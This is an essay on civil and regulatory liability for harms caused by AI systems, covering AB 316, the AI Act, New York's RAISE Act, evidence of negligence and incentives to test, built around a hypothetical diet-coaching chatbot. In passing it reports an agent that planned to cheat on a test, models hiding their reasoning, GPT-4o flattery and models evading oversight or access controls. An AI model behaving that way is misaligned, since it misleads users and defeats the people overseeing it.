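Since 1 January 2026, California has barred one defence in civil cases. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". AB 316 does not create a new offence or change what claimants must prove about fault.

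In a statement from her office, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, referred to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. It is less clear how often the defence would have succeeded. A California Legislature analysis noted that no statute explicitly addressed it and that, without the bill, judges would have had to decide. Ordinary negligence law already made developers responsible for carelessly releasing a system that acts by itself.

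Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. AB 316 may do little for regulators, because it covers lawsuits over harm "to the plaintiff", and a state seeking a penalty is usually not the injured party.

### Duties to look for gaps

In a negligence case, a skipped safety test matters only if someone was hurt and the test would probably have prevented the injury. Legislators can remove the need to prove either point by making the test compulsory.

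Article 9 of the AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. Developers must identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must also test the system, consider its effects on children and other vulnerable people, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. A developer that never looks for specification gaps breaks the law even if its system turns out to be harmless. The maximum fine is generally €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

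These duties are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover the most powerful AI models, and their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York amended its law to follow California's closely.

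The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", without having to prove intent, negligence or injury. However, a misleading statement is not a violation if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

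OpenAI's security tests illustrate the difference from negligence. The New York framework must cover a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get round oversight. If a developer promises in its framework to monitor every hacking test live, then runs one unmonitored, New York could seek a penalty once the law is in force, even if the models never left the test environment. The break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, might not have to be reported as a "critical safety incident", because loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to defeat its controls, but only if the deception reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk.

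A developer can break only the promises it makes, so a vague framework is safer for it than a precise one. New York reduces this problem by listing ten subjects that the framework must address "in detail" and by making developers publish their reasons for any material change. But the penalties are small for companies of this size. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut New York's maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. California's limit is $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, while the AI Act allows fines of up to 7 percent for manipulation.

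### The diet coach under each rule

Suppose a small company sells the diet coach in Europe, Texas and California, and the coach's praise for fasting puts a user in hospital. The table compares four versions of what happened inside the company, assuming that the praise counts as manipulation under the AI Act and that *Deutsche Wohnen* applies to the Act's fines.

| Rule | Careful tests found nothing | Nobody tested for eating disorders | Manager knew the danger and left the filter off | Developer trained the coach to praise fasting to keep customers |
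|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Probably no breach | Probably a breach | Breach | Breach |
| AI Act, fine | None | Possible, for negligence | Probably higher | Probably highest |
| FTC unfairness | Possible order to change the coach | Likely order | Likely order | Likely order |
| Texas Act | No violation | No violation | Probably no violation | Possible violation |
| AB 316, in a private suit | Developer can argue that the harm was unforeseeable | Developer cannot blame the coach's autonomy | Same | Same |
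| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Do not apply | Do not apply | Do not apply | Do not apply |

In Europe, the dispute might be more about whether a compliment is a manipulative technique than about fault. The developer would call it ordinary encouragement. An authority would reply that the coach had learned whom to compliment, and that a starving person would find it hard to resist. The woman could seek compensation under the Product Liability Directive, whatever the authority decided.

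SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not apply because the company is too small and one person's illness is not a catastrophe under either law. Article 9 would not cover an ordinary diet coach, but it might if the company sold the coach as a medical device. In that case, the company that never tested for eating disorders could be in breach on the day of release, before any customer collapsed. Chatbots have no equivalent of the vehicle recall system, but if they did, the company would have to fix the coach in all four versions.

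### Should penalties depend on fault?

The best argument for penalties based on effect is that carelessness is hard to prove. Suppose a developer can spend €300,000 on precautions that cut the chance of a serious harm from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the fine is €10 million. If the fine depends only on the harm, the precautions reduce the expected fine from €500,000 to €100,000. The €400,000 saving exceeds their cost, so the developer has a financial reason to take them.

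Now suppose that the authority can fine only careless developers, and proves carelessness 40 percent of the time. A developer that skips the precautions expects to pay 5 percent × 40 percent × €10 million, or €200,000, while one that takes them expects to pay nothing. The precautions now save only €200,000, so a developer that cares only about money will skip them. With these figures, the fault-based fine gives developers a stronger incentive only if the authority can prove carelessness more than 80 percent of the time.

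That calculation leaves out the careful developers who would still pay €10 million in the unlucky 1 percent of cases. For them the fine works like a tax on selling the product, and small companies may not survive it. The fine is also hard to justify as punishment, since these developers did what a reasonable company should do. The usual argument for strict liability, that injured people should not bear the cost, does not apply either, because fines normally go to the state. Anton Dahbura of Johns Hopkins University told the Tribune that regulators should concentrate on outcomes, whatever the technology. That principle works well for deciding which products need fixing, but less well for deciding whom to punish.

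Unlike fines, orders to repair or withdraw a product do not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. They protect the next user, who is in the same danger whether the developer was unlucky or malicious. Vehicle regulators have issued such orders on this basis for decades. The Texas Act makes even an order to stop depend on intent, so the attorney general cannot use the Act to make a careless developer fix the coach. This restriction is harder to defend than limiting fines to deliberate wrongdoing.

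For fines, legislators could still require fault but make the company prove that it took care, since it has the test results and the messages. A developer that took care and kept good records would not be fined, and the authority would not lose a case just because it could not find the right document. Texas does the opposite and presumes that the company took care. Reversing the burden would be harder to justify for very large fines, which can resemble criminal punishment, and it would favour companies that can afford to document everything.

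## What evidence separates honest error from cutting corners?

The diet coach's developer faces very different penalties depending on what happened inside the company. In a real dispute, the company calls the injury an honest mistake, the injured woman says the company cut corners, and someone has to work out what happened from emails, test results and logs.

### Reconstructing the decision

An investigator should start with a particular decision and go back to the day someone made it. Suppose the company's records show that on 4 May a tester sent the product manager transcripts of the coach praising a user for fasting. On 11 May an engineer estimated that tests on simulated users with eating disorders would take two weeks and cost $30,000. On 14 May the manager dropped those tests over the objections of the company's dietitian. The coach went on sale on 1 June, and the first complaint about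 fasting arrived on 9 June. A customer went to hospital on 20 June, and two days later an engineer switched on a filter that blocked the praise.

The manager decided on 14 May to drop the tests, and after 9 June to keep selling the coach unchanged. For each decision, the investigator needs to establish what people knew at the time, which precautions they could have taken and at what cost, who objected, and who had the final say. The June complaint is central to the second decision but came too late to affect the first, so the manager could have been merely careless in May but reckless in June.

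It also helps to look for precautions that nobody considered. The manager may say truthfully that the launch could not wait two weeks, but if the filter took an afternoon to switch on, the investigator should ask why he never suggested it.

The investigator also has to work out what the software did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of such incidents into three groups: how developers built the system, the circumstances it was working in, and errors in how it understood or carried out its task. A badly chosen reward usually belongs in the first group. To test these explanations, the paper recommends collecting activity logs, system documentation, and information about any tools the system used.

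For an agent that acts on other computers, the logs should also show whose account it used for each action. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), this helps to establish whether an incident resulted from poor account management or from an agent getting round access controls. In the first case, someone gave the agent access it should not have had, whereas in the second the company had at least restricted its access.

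### What the records can show

Most evidence that a company was careless also has an innocent explanation, and for some companies that explanation is true. The table lists the main kinds of evidence and what would help to distinguish carelessness from honest error.

| Evidence | What it suggests | Innocent explanation | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run, waived or shortened | Thorough tests suggest care; a dropped test suggests haste | The dropped test duplicated another or did not suit the product | A written reason from before launch; whether the test had found problems in earlier versions |
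| Recorded dissent | Managers knew of the danger | Staff object to most launches, and this objection was vague | How specific the objection was, who read it, and how they answered |
| Edits to behaviour specifications | The company relaxed a safety rule on purpose | The old rule did harm too, for example by turning away people who needed help | Drafts and comments that give the reason; tests of the new rule |
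| Launch metrics | Managers put growth ahead of safety | Every business counts its users, and other staff tracked safety | Whether a bad safety result could stop the launch; which figures decided people's bonuses |
| Staffing and deadlines | Testers had too little time to find the problem | The product was simple and needed few testers | Requests for more time or people, and the replies |
| Response to early incidents | The company accepted the harm | Early reports were unclear or seemed unrelated | The time between a clear report and a fix; what staff did meanwhile |
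| Deletion or concealment | People knew they had done something wrong | The company deletes old files on a schedule | Whether deletion began after a complaint; whether staff chose which files to delete |

A company can also skip a test without leaving a record of a waiver if the test was never on its checklist. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for problems such as deception more to track progress. Launches did not require a test for flattery, so nobody waived one before the GPT-4o update. An investigator should therefore compare a company's tests with the hazards its staff were discussing, as well as with its checklist.

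Recorded dissent is easy to misread, because whether objections appear on file may depend on how free employees felt to object. The reply to an objection is often better evidence. If the manager never answered the dietitian, he may not have understood her, but if he wrote back that an early launch was worth a few unhappy dieters, he knowingly accepted the danger, which is worse than carelessness.

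A company's response to early incidents is usually easier to judge because it has dates. Two days after OpenAI finished releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o, it changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began withdrawing that version. This is good evidence that the company was not determined to have a flattering chatbot whatever the consequences, though it doesn't excuse the failure to test for flattery before release.

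Concealment mainly shows what people knew when they hid something, though it may be the most damaging item in the table. Volkswagen's engineers gave regulators false explanations while the cheating was still going on, so those explanations are good evidence of intent. An employee who panics and deletes emails after an accident, however, may be hiding an embarrassing but honest mistake.

### Would a competent peer have done the same?

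In 1978 the English judge Lord Denning ruled that a single failure can justify dismissal from a job that demands great skill and in which small lapses are very dangerous. The psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, objected that everyone makes mistakes, so an airline following this principle would eventually have to sack all its pilots.

Reason preferred a "substitution test", which he credited to Neil Johnston. Under this test, blaming a person for a mistake is pointless, and may hide a fault in the organisation, if someone with similar training and experience would probably have done the same, seeing only what that person could see at the time. Reason also suggested asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have made the same kind of mistake.

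The test separates blameless errors from possibly negligent ones, but not errors from violations, which are deliberate breaches of safety rules. Reason's decision tree identifies violations at an earlier step, based on whether the person was knowingly violating safe operating procedures. The *Decision making chart* from Traficom, Finland's transport agency, follows the same scheme.

Suppose an engineer at the diet-coach company gave users' ratings too much weight in training but broke no rule. The investigator would ask several experienced engineers what weight they would have chosen with the same information. If their choices were similar to his, the error was probably blameless. If not, the investigator would ask whether the company had failed to train him properly or had given him a job he was not ready for. Reason would consider the engineer possibly negligent only if the company had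 done neither.

If the company's rules required the test the manager dropped, he knowingly broke a rule, and the investigator would ask whether that rule was available, workable, intelligible and correct. If it demanded 500 hours of testing in three days, nobody could have followed it, and Reason would blame the system more than the manager. If the rule was sound, breaking it may have been reckless.

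A slip is also more serious if it happens during a violation. An engineer who mistypes a number in the reward formula has made an ordinary error. If he had bypassed the required code review, he is more to blame for the same typo, because he should have known that errors were more likely to get through.

A person can fail the substitution test and still deserve little blame. Reason's example is the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the 1988 Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. A properly trained technician would not have wired the signal box that way. But this man was hardworking and largely self-taught, and he had picked up bad habits because nobody trained or supervised him adequately. Reason intended people to apply the tree separately to each unsafe act, so an investigator would go on to examine the managers who left him without adequate supervision.

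Asking the manager's peers what they would have done fails when the whole industry is careless. If no chatbot company tests its products on people with eating disorders, peers who trained at similar companies and faced similar deadlines can truthfully say that they would have dropped the test too. But negligence depends on what competent people should have done, which is why the tug owners without radios lost their case. An investigator can partly correct for this by consulting people from neighbouring fields, such as a crisis helpline supervisor, who may find it extraordinary that nobody checked how the coach talks to a starving customer.

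A similar problem arises when the company caused its own ignorance. If the manager had told the support desk not to forward complaints, a replacement who never saw them would also have kept selling the coach. So the investigator also has to apply the test to the manager's instruction.

### Putting odds on a waived test

An investigator who finds that a company waived a test still has to decide how strongly this suggests carelessness. In principle, the investigator can use Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds that the company was careless by how many times more common waived tests are in careless companies than in honest ones. Nobody has measured how often careless developers waive tests, so any figures used in this calculation would be invented.

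Suppose that, among companies whose chatbots have hurt someone, one is careless for every two that made an honest error. The odds of carelessness are then 1 to 2. Suppose also that 60 percent of the careless companies waived a relevant safety test, compared with 15 percent of the honest ones. A waiver is four times as common among careless companies, so

*1/2 × 60/15 = 2/1*

and the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of carelessness. The same sum is easier to follow with whole companies. Of 300 companies, 100 are careless and 200 honest. Sixty of the careless ones and 30 of the honest ones waived the test, so 60 of the 90 companies with a waiver, or 67 percent, were careless.

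That would be enough for a claimant who has to prove carelessness on the balance of probabilities, but it leaves a one in three chance that the company made an honest error. If the company had run the test, the odds of carelessness would have fallen to about 1 to 4.

Suppose the investigator learns of the waiver from an internal memo and then reads about it in a newspaper. If he multiplies by four again, the odds rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent. This is a mistake if the journalist relied on the same memo. Once the company has waived the test, the article is just as likely to appear whether the company was careless or honest, so the odds should stay at 2 to 1. The article could at most make him more confident that the waiver happened.

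Many reports on AI incidents repeat one company's account, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o update mentions the expert testers' unease, but its source is OpenAI's own explanation, so the two documents count as one piece of evidence on that point. The brief also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. His remark adds information about the cause, although it also comes from inside OpenAI.

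A second waived test would be further evidence of carelessness, but it probably wouldn't multiply the odds by four again, because a single deadline may have caused both waivers. If 90 percent of the careless companies that waived one test also waived the other, compared with 60 percent of the honest ones, the second waiver would multiply the odds of carelessness by only 1.5, from 2:1 to 3:1.

The answer also depends heavily on the starting odds. Reason thought that perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts were blameless. If the odds of corner-cutting start at 1 to 9, a waived test raises them only to 4 to 9, or 31 percent. Tietz (1993), in *Strict Products Liability, Design Defects and Corporate Decision-Making*, was much more suspicious, arguing that manufacturers know about their design risks in all but the rarest cases and frequently choose a riskier design when neither cost nor anything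 else justifies it. Someone who shared his view might start at 2 to 1 and reach 8 to 1 after one waived test.

Reason was writing mainly about pilots, technicians and others who work directly with dangerous equipment, while Tietz was writing about companies' design choices, which are closer to the choice of an AI system's objective. But Tietz drew his examples, including cars, tampons and intrauterine devices, from products already known to be dangerous. This sample leaves out companies that chose the safer design, so it cannot show how common carelessness is.

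A waived test also does little to distinguish carelessness from recklessness, because reckless companies may waive tests about as often as careless ones. An investigator would need evidence of what the manager understood, such as his reply to the tester's transcripts.

### When no single employee knew

Knowledge inside a company is often scattered. The tester may know that the coach praises fasting, while a marketing analyst knows that hundreds of customers have set dangerously low target weights. If the two never speak, it is unclear whether the company "knows" that it is encouraging people with eating disorders to starve.

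The best-known case on combining what different employees know is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer withdrew more than that by handing one teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank did not report the withdrawals. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted the bank but acquitted two former head tellers of helping it break the law.

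The appeals court upheld the conviction and called the instruction necessary because large companies divide knowledge among their departments. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* explains that without such a rule, managers could avoid criminal liability by separating employees so that none of them knew everything.

Combined knowledge was not enough to convict the bank, because prosecutors also had to prove that it broke the law wilfully. The judge allowed jurors to find wilfulness if an employee had acted wilfully or the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". They could consider how the bank had trained its staff, whether it had checked their compliance, and how it had responded to warnings. On 7 August 1984 law-enforcement officers told the bank that the withdrawals were reportable. It still had eight days to report the latest one on time, but it reported nothing until the following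 May, after receiving a grand jury subpoena. The charges covered only earlier failures to report, but the court let jurors treat this inaction as evidence of the bank's state of mind at the time of those failures.

The D.C. Circuit (2010) refused to apply the same theory to the False Claims Act, which penalises contractors for knowingly making false claims for government money. SAIC had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material while also working with companies that had an interest in the subject. The trial judge had told jurors to combine what all of SAIC's employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The jurors had found SAIC liable, and the damages and penalties had come to about $6.5 million.

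The appeals court threw out that part of the judgment because the instruction might have led jurors to punish SAIC for negligence, such as departments failing to communicate. But it also said that a company's structure could help prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness if it prevented the company from learning that its claims were false. A company therefore cannot use its separate departments as a defense if it kept them apart to avoid finding out.

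In *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) think the doctrine has little force in criminal cases that require intent. They are lawyers at Covington & Burling and write mainly for companies that might face prosecution. They note that courts have generally refused to combine innocent pieces of knowledge into a guilty intent. In a prosecution of the California utility PG&E, for example, the judge told jurors in 2016 that they needed to find that a particular employee had acted wilfully. In 2025, senior Justice Department officials said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they had enough evidence to charge an individual.

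Nyquist and her co-authors also read the bank case narrowly. They say the appeals court ultimately relied on one head teller, who allegedly knew that a withdrawal was reportable and ignored it because the man was "a good customer". This is a fair reading of that part of the opinion, but the jury had acquitted that teller and may have convicted the bank for its indifference as an organisation.

In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis raises a different objection, that the law uses the same doctrine for every corporation, although what knowledge means in practice varies with a company's size and industry. The tester and the analyst at a start-up with six employees probably share a desk, but at a company with 6,000 they may have no reason to know each other's names.

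This dispute matters more for punitive damages and crimes than for negligence. In a negligence case, a court can ask whether a reasonable company would have made sure that the tester's findings reached someone who knew about the customers. At OpenAI, one team saw models using an unapproved channel in May 2026, and others handled the July takeover. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, combining what they knew would not prove that anyone consciously took a risk.

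An investigator should find out why safety findings did not reach the people who approve launches. Two busy teams with separate mailing lists suggest poor organisation, while an instruction to withhold the findings suggests that someone wanted the approvers not to know.

### What the evidence may never show

Legal privilege may put some of the best evidence out of reach. It protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers when it seeks legal advice. The underlying facts are not privileged, so copying a lawyer into an email does not make the tester's transcripts secret. But after an injury, a company may have lawyers interview its staff and write a report, which could contain the clearest account of who knew what. The injured woman may never see that report, and California law forbids jurors to draw any inference from a claim of privilege.

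Other evidence may no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues note that AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as a model's written reasoning. They recommend that developers and deployers keep such records and give them to investigators on request. A company may have deleted old conversations for a good reason, such as protecting users' privacy. In American federal courts, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company only if the company destroyed them, or let them disappear, to keep them from the other side. If the company was merely careless, the judge can order only milder remedies.

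Even with complete logs, investigators may not be able to explain why a model behaved as it did. OpenAI had all the records of the GPT-4o update but could say only that several changes in combination "may have played a part". A model's written reasoning can help. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a test. But they also cite research showing that penalising models for such reasoning can teach them to hide what they are doing.

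This uncertainty hinders proof of causation more than proof of fault. For fault, *Operational Agency* proposes using the system's features as evidence about the people behind it. A court would treat the goals the system pursues as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care.

The safety features are useful evidence because people chose them. The system's goals are much weaker evidence when its objective may be misspecified. The racing boat's circling, for example, is not evidence of what OpenAI's researchers wanted.

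Under *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person cannot use repairs made after the injury to prove negligence, a design defect or the need for a warning. This applies to the diet coach's filter, which the developer switched on two days after a customer went to hospital, even though many people would take that as an admission that the developer should have done so earlier. According to the official notes, a repair is "equally consistent" with a mere accident, and courts do not want to discourage companies from making their products safer. The rule can also cover changes to company policy and the dismissal of employees.

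The rule has exceptions. If the developer claims that a filter was impossible, the woman can use the later filter to prove otherwise. The developer can usually keep that evidence out by conceding that a filter was feasible, but then it can no longer argue that it had no way to block the praise. The rule also applies only to changes made after the injury in question. If another customer collapsed on 25 June because her app had not yet updated, the rule would not stop her from using the 22 June repair as evidence, because it came before her injury.

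Courts disagree about what else the rule covers. McQuillan (2023), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, blames this partly on the rule's wording, which never expressly defines the measures it excludes. An important question for AI companies is whether the rule covers a published explanation of what went wrong. Some federal courts have admitted investigation reports written after an accident, reasoning that a report does not itself make the product safer. On that view, someone suing over the GPT-4o update could use OpenAI's description of its missing test to prove negligence, but not the sycophancy test it added afterwards. California has a similar rule for negligence but does not apply it to strict product liability, so the same repair may be admissible there to prove strict liability but not negligence.

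## Does punishing what a company knew discourage it from looking?

Rule 407 protects a company that repairs its product after an injury, but it doesn't protect the tests and memos its staff wrote before the injury. Those documents can turn a negligence case into one about recklessness. The diet-coach manager who understood the tester's report and left the filter off exposed his company to punitive damages, which a developer that never tested would probably avoid. Another manager could conclude that it is safer not to let testers write reports.

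Ignorance is not a complete defence, but without the report the injured woman would struggle to prove that the company consciously disregarded the danger, and perhaps even that the danger was foreseeable.

### When it pays not to look

A company's incentive to test depends on what it might find. Suppose a test costs $30,000 and there is a 10 percent chance that the coach has a dangerous flaw. Half of the possible flaws would cost $100,000 to fix. The other half have no fix, so the company would have to withdraw the coach and lose $3 million in profit. If it sells a flawed coach, it will owe $1 million in compensation, plus $4 million in punitive damages if it knew about the flaw.

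A company that doesn't test expects to pay 10 percent of $1 million, or $100,000. A company that tests pays $30,000 for the test and expects to spend $5,000 on repairs. If it finds a flaw it can't fix, it withdraws the coach because that is cheaper than paying $5 million. The possibility of withdrawal adds an expected $150,000, bringing the total to $185,000, so the company expects to save $85,000 by not testing.

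Without punitive damages, a company that found an unfixable flaw would keep selling the coach and pay the compensation. Testing would then cost $85,000 in all, less than $100,000, so the company would test and at least repair the fixable flaws. In this example, the threat of punishment leaves both kinds of flaw in the product.

The result changes if most flaws are cheap to fix. If nine in ten were, testing would cost $69,000 even with punitive damages, and the company would test. A filter that blocks praise for fasting is cheap, but an objective the whole business depends on, such as engagement, is expensive to change, so companies with that kind of objective have the most reason not to study its effects.

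### Do jurors punish the analysis itself?

The economist Kip Viscusi thinks jurors make the problem worse by punishing companies for weighing safety against cost, even when the companies do it properly. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), he tested this on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each read one version of a case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. In the main versions, the company had not adopted a safer design that would have cost $400 a car, or $40 million in all, and prevented ten expected deaths. Participants learned that courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation. They read standard jury instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages.

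*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reports these results and those of a follow-up with 206 more people, which are shown in the last two rows.

| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought any risk was insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000 | Unchanged | $3.5 million |
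| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, as the road-safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that played no part in the decision | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

Analysing the risk did not protect the company from punishment. Using the regulator's higher value of life, $3 million, made the typical award ten times as large as with no analysis. Viscusi suggests that this figure served as an anchor, and that participants felt they had to exceed it to make the company take safety more seriously. His summaries are inconsistent on whether analysis also made punitive damages more frequent, so the finding on award size is firmer. But doing no analysis did not protect the company either, since 85 percent of participants still wanted to punish it.

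The psychologist Robert MacCoun accepted these results for the sake of argument but doubted Viscusi's explanation, which was hindsight bias. His *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* points out that every participant knew about the accident, and that Viscusi had no evidence that those who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. People may instead object to trading lives for money, which would be a disagreement about values and not a mistake. The last row of the table suggests that some of them can be persuaded.

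MacCoun also explains that a study like this can show that a bias exists, but not how large it is in real trials, where lawyers argue back and jurors deliberate together. Groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals.

Some of the participants may also have been right about the company. Viscusi later wrote that the typical estimate of the value of a life at the time was about $7 million. At that value, preventing ten deaths was worth $70 million, so the company should have spent the $40 million.

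In the most famous real case Viscusi discusses, too, the jurors may have been punishing a bad decision as well as the analysis behind it. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM) after a Chevrolet Malibu caught fire in a crash and six people suffered severe burns. A GM memo had valued preventing deaths from such fires at no more than $2.40 a car, while the victims' lawyers said moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. Viscusi calculates that the benefit was really about $77 a car, far more than the lawyers' figure for moving the tank.

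Viscusi believes that verdicts like this taught carmakers to stop analysing risks. Before GM's 2014 recall over faulty ignition switches, which had caused at least 13 deaths, it told staff to avoid the word "defect". Its 315-page investigation report mentions no safety studies of the switch. These facts fit his theory but do not prove that earlier verdicts caused GM's behaviour. GM still had to pay a $35 million fine, the maximum for failing to report the defect, and recall 29 million vehicles for this and other faults.

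### Untested chemicals and untested chatbots

The law on toxic products gives manufacturers a stronger reason not to look, according to the law professor Wendy Wagner in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). Cancer may appear decades after exposure to a chemical, and the victim must produce scientific evidence that the chemical can cause it. If the manufacturer never ran the studies, probably nobody else did, and the claim fails. If it ran them and found a danger, it supplied the victim's evidence. Wagner calls these effects "immunity for ignorance" and "penalty for knowledge". She reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of chemicals on the market.

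Her argument applies less well to a diet coach. Wagner acknowledges that it may not hold for injuries that appear immediately, and that it assumes only the manufacturer is likely to do the research. The woman in the story collapsed within days and has the transcripts, and anyone with an account can test the coach by pretending to be starving and recording its replies.

A company that decides not to look for problems can't assume that outsiders won't look either, because outside researchers have already helped build a case against a technology company. NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence From CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) describes how the center's co-director, Damon McCoy, provided research for the New Mexico trial of Meta. According to Northeastern Global News, the trial also drew on Laura Edelson's research into Meta's safety features.

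But outside researchers can't see what training rewarded, how many users received a dangerous answer, or how a withdrawn version of the model behaved. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are closer to Wagner's cancers. They develop over months and have many possible causes, and the company holds the usage records. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* notes that the public has much less information about how AI products affect people in everyday use than about AI companies' research on their models.

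### Suspecting the truth and avoiding it

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat people as if they knew something when they suspected it and avoided finding out. The US Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had bought a fryer made by its French competitor SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying. He missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha sold its fryers to an American company.

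The Court required that the defendant both believe there is "a high probability that a fact exists" and take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". It found enough evidence of both against Pentalpha. But it rejected the lower court's test, which required only deliberate indifference to a known risk, because someone can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant.

A manager meets both conditions if he suspects that the coach is praising starvation and tells the support desk to stop forwarding complaints so that he won't find out. The doctrine doesn't cover a founder who never thought about eating disorders and so meets neither condition. It also doesn't cover a manager who strongly suspects a problem but never orders a test, although he may still be reckless. A general rule against writing down safety concerns is a harder case because, although the rule is deliberate, a claimant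 would have to show that the people behind it thought a particular danger was highly probable.

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court applied willful blindness, a criminal-law doctrine, in a civil patent case for the first time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011). State courts decide for themselves whether willful blindness can support punitive damages under state law.

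### What happened to Meta's researchers

Meta is the best recent example because so many of its documents are public. Tennessee's attorney general took the company to trial in July 2026, accusing it of concealing harm to teenagers' mental health. Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury* reports that he argued Meta's employees learned of the danger from its own research programme, but that the public "warning never came". The following month, a former Meta researcher told jurors that the company had unethically suppressed and interfered with internal research (Yuan, 2026, *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears*).

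Meta's side gave a different reason for secrecy. According to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a senior data analyst testified that the company should not publish its user research because it would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented", as he had seen happen after a famous leak. This concern is reasonable, since a slide about a small survey can look like proof of harm in a newspaper. The trial did not resolve who was right, because Tennessee and Meta settled (Hall, 2026, *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media lawsuit*).

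The analyst's answer does not explain why a company would refuse to do any research, because nobody can misrepresent a study that doesn't exist. In October, newly unredacted court documents indicated that Meta had rebuffed employees' efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. O'Connor (2026), in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, is more troubled by what she considers explicit plans to bias studies through their design. For example, a company could survey only people who still use its app and miss those who left because it made them miserable.

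Another court filing alleges that Meta concealed a study it had carried out, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media's Mental Health Impact*. According to the filing, one employee thought the study did "show causal impact on social comparison", and another compared hiding the results to the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. If that is true, the second employee's warning made Meta's position worse, so a cynical executive might wish that nobody had written it.

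It is less clear that lawsuits made Meta reluctant to look. A CNBC report quoted on Currier's blog says Meta began clamping down on its research teams after Frances Haugen, a former employee, became a prominent whistleblower. That was years before the 2026 verdicts, so bad publicity may have mattered more than the prospect of damages. CNBC also says OpenAI and Anthropic later invested heavily in researchers, which suggests the risk of creating evidence does not always stop companies from looking. But studying how a model behaves is less likely to threaten the business than studying how it affects paying customers.

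### What would make companies look?

Legislators can require companies to test, as Europe's AI Act will for high-risk systems. Wagner's figures suggest that such requirements work. A 1984 study by the National Research Council found enough data to assess, at least partly, the safety of 94 percent of pesticides, which were subject to testing rules, but only about 10 percent of unregulated chemicals. In the example with the unfixable flaw, a compulsory test combined with punitive damages would lead the company to repair or withdraw every flawed coach.

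Requiring companies to test their products costs them money and needs a capable regulator. By 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency had received complete test data for only six chemicals under one of its testing programmes, and had not finished assessing any of them. A fixed AI test also creates a new objective, because a developer can train its model to pass the test without making the model safer.

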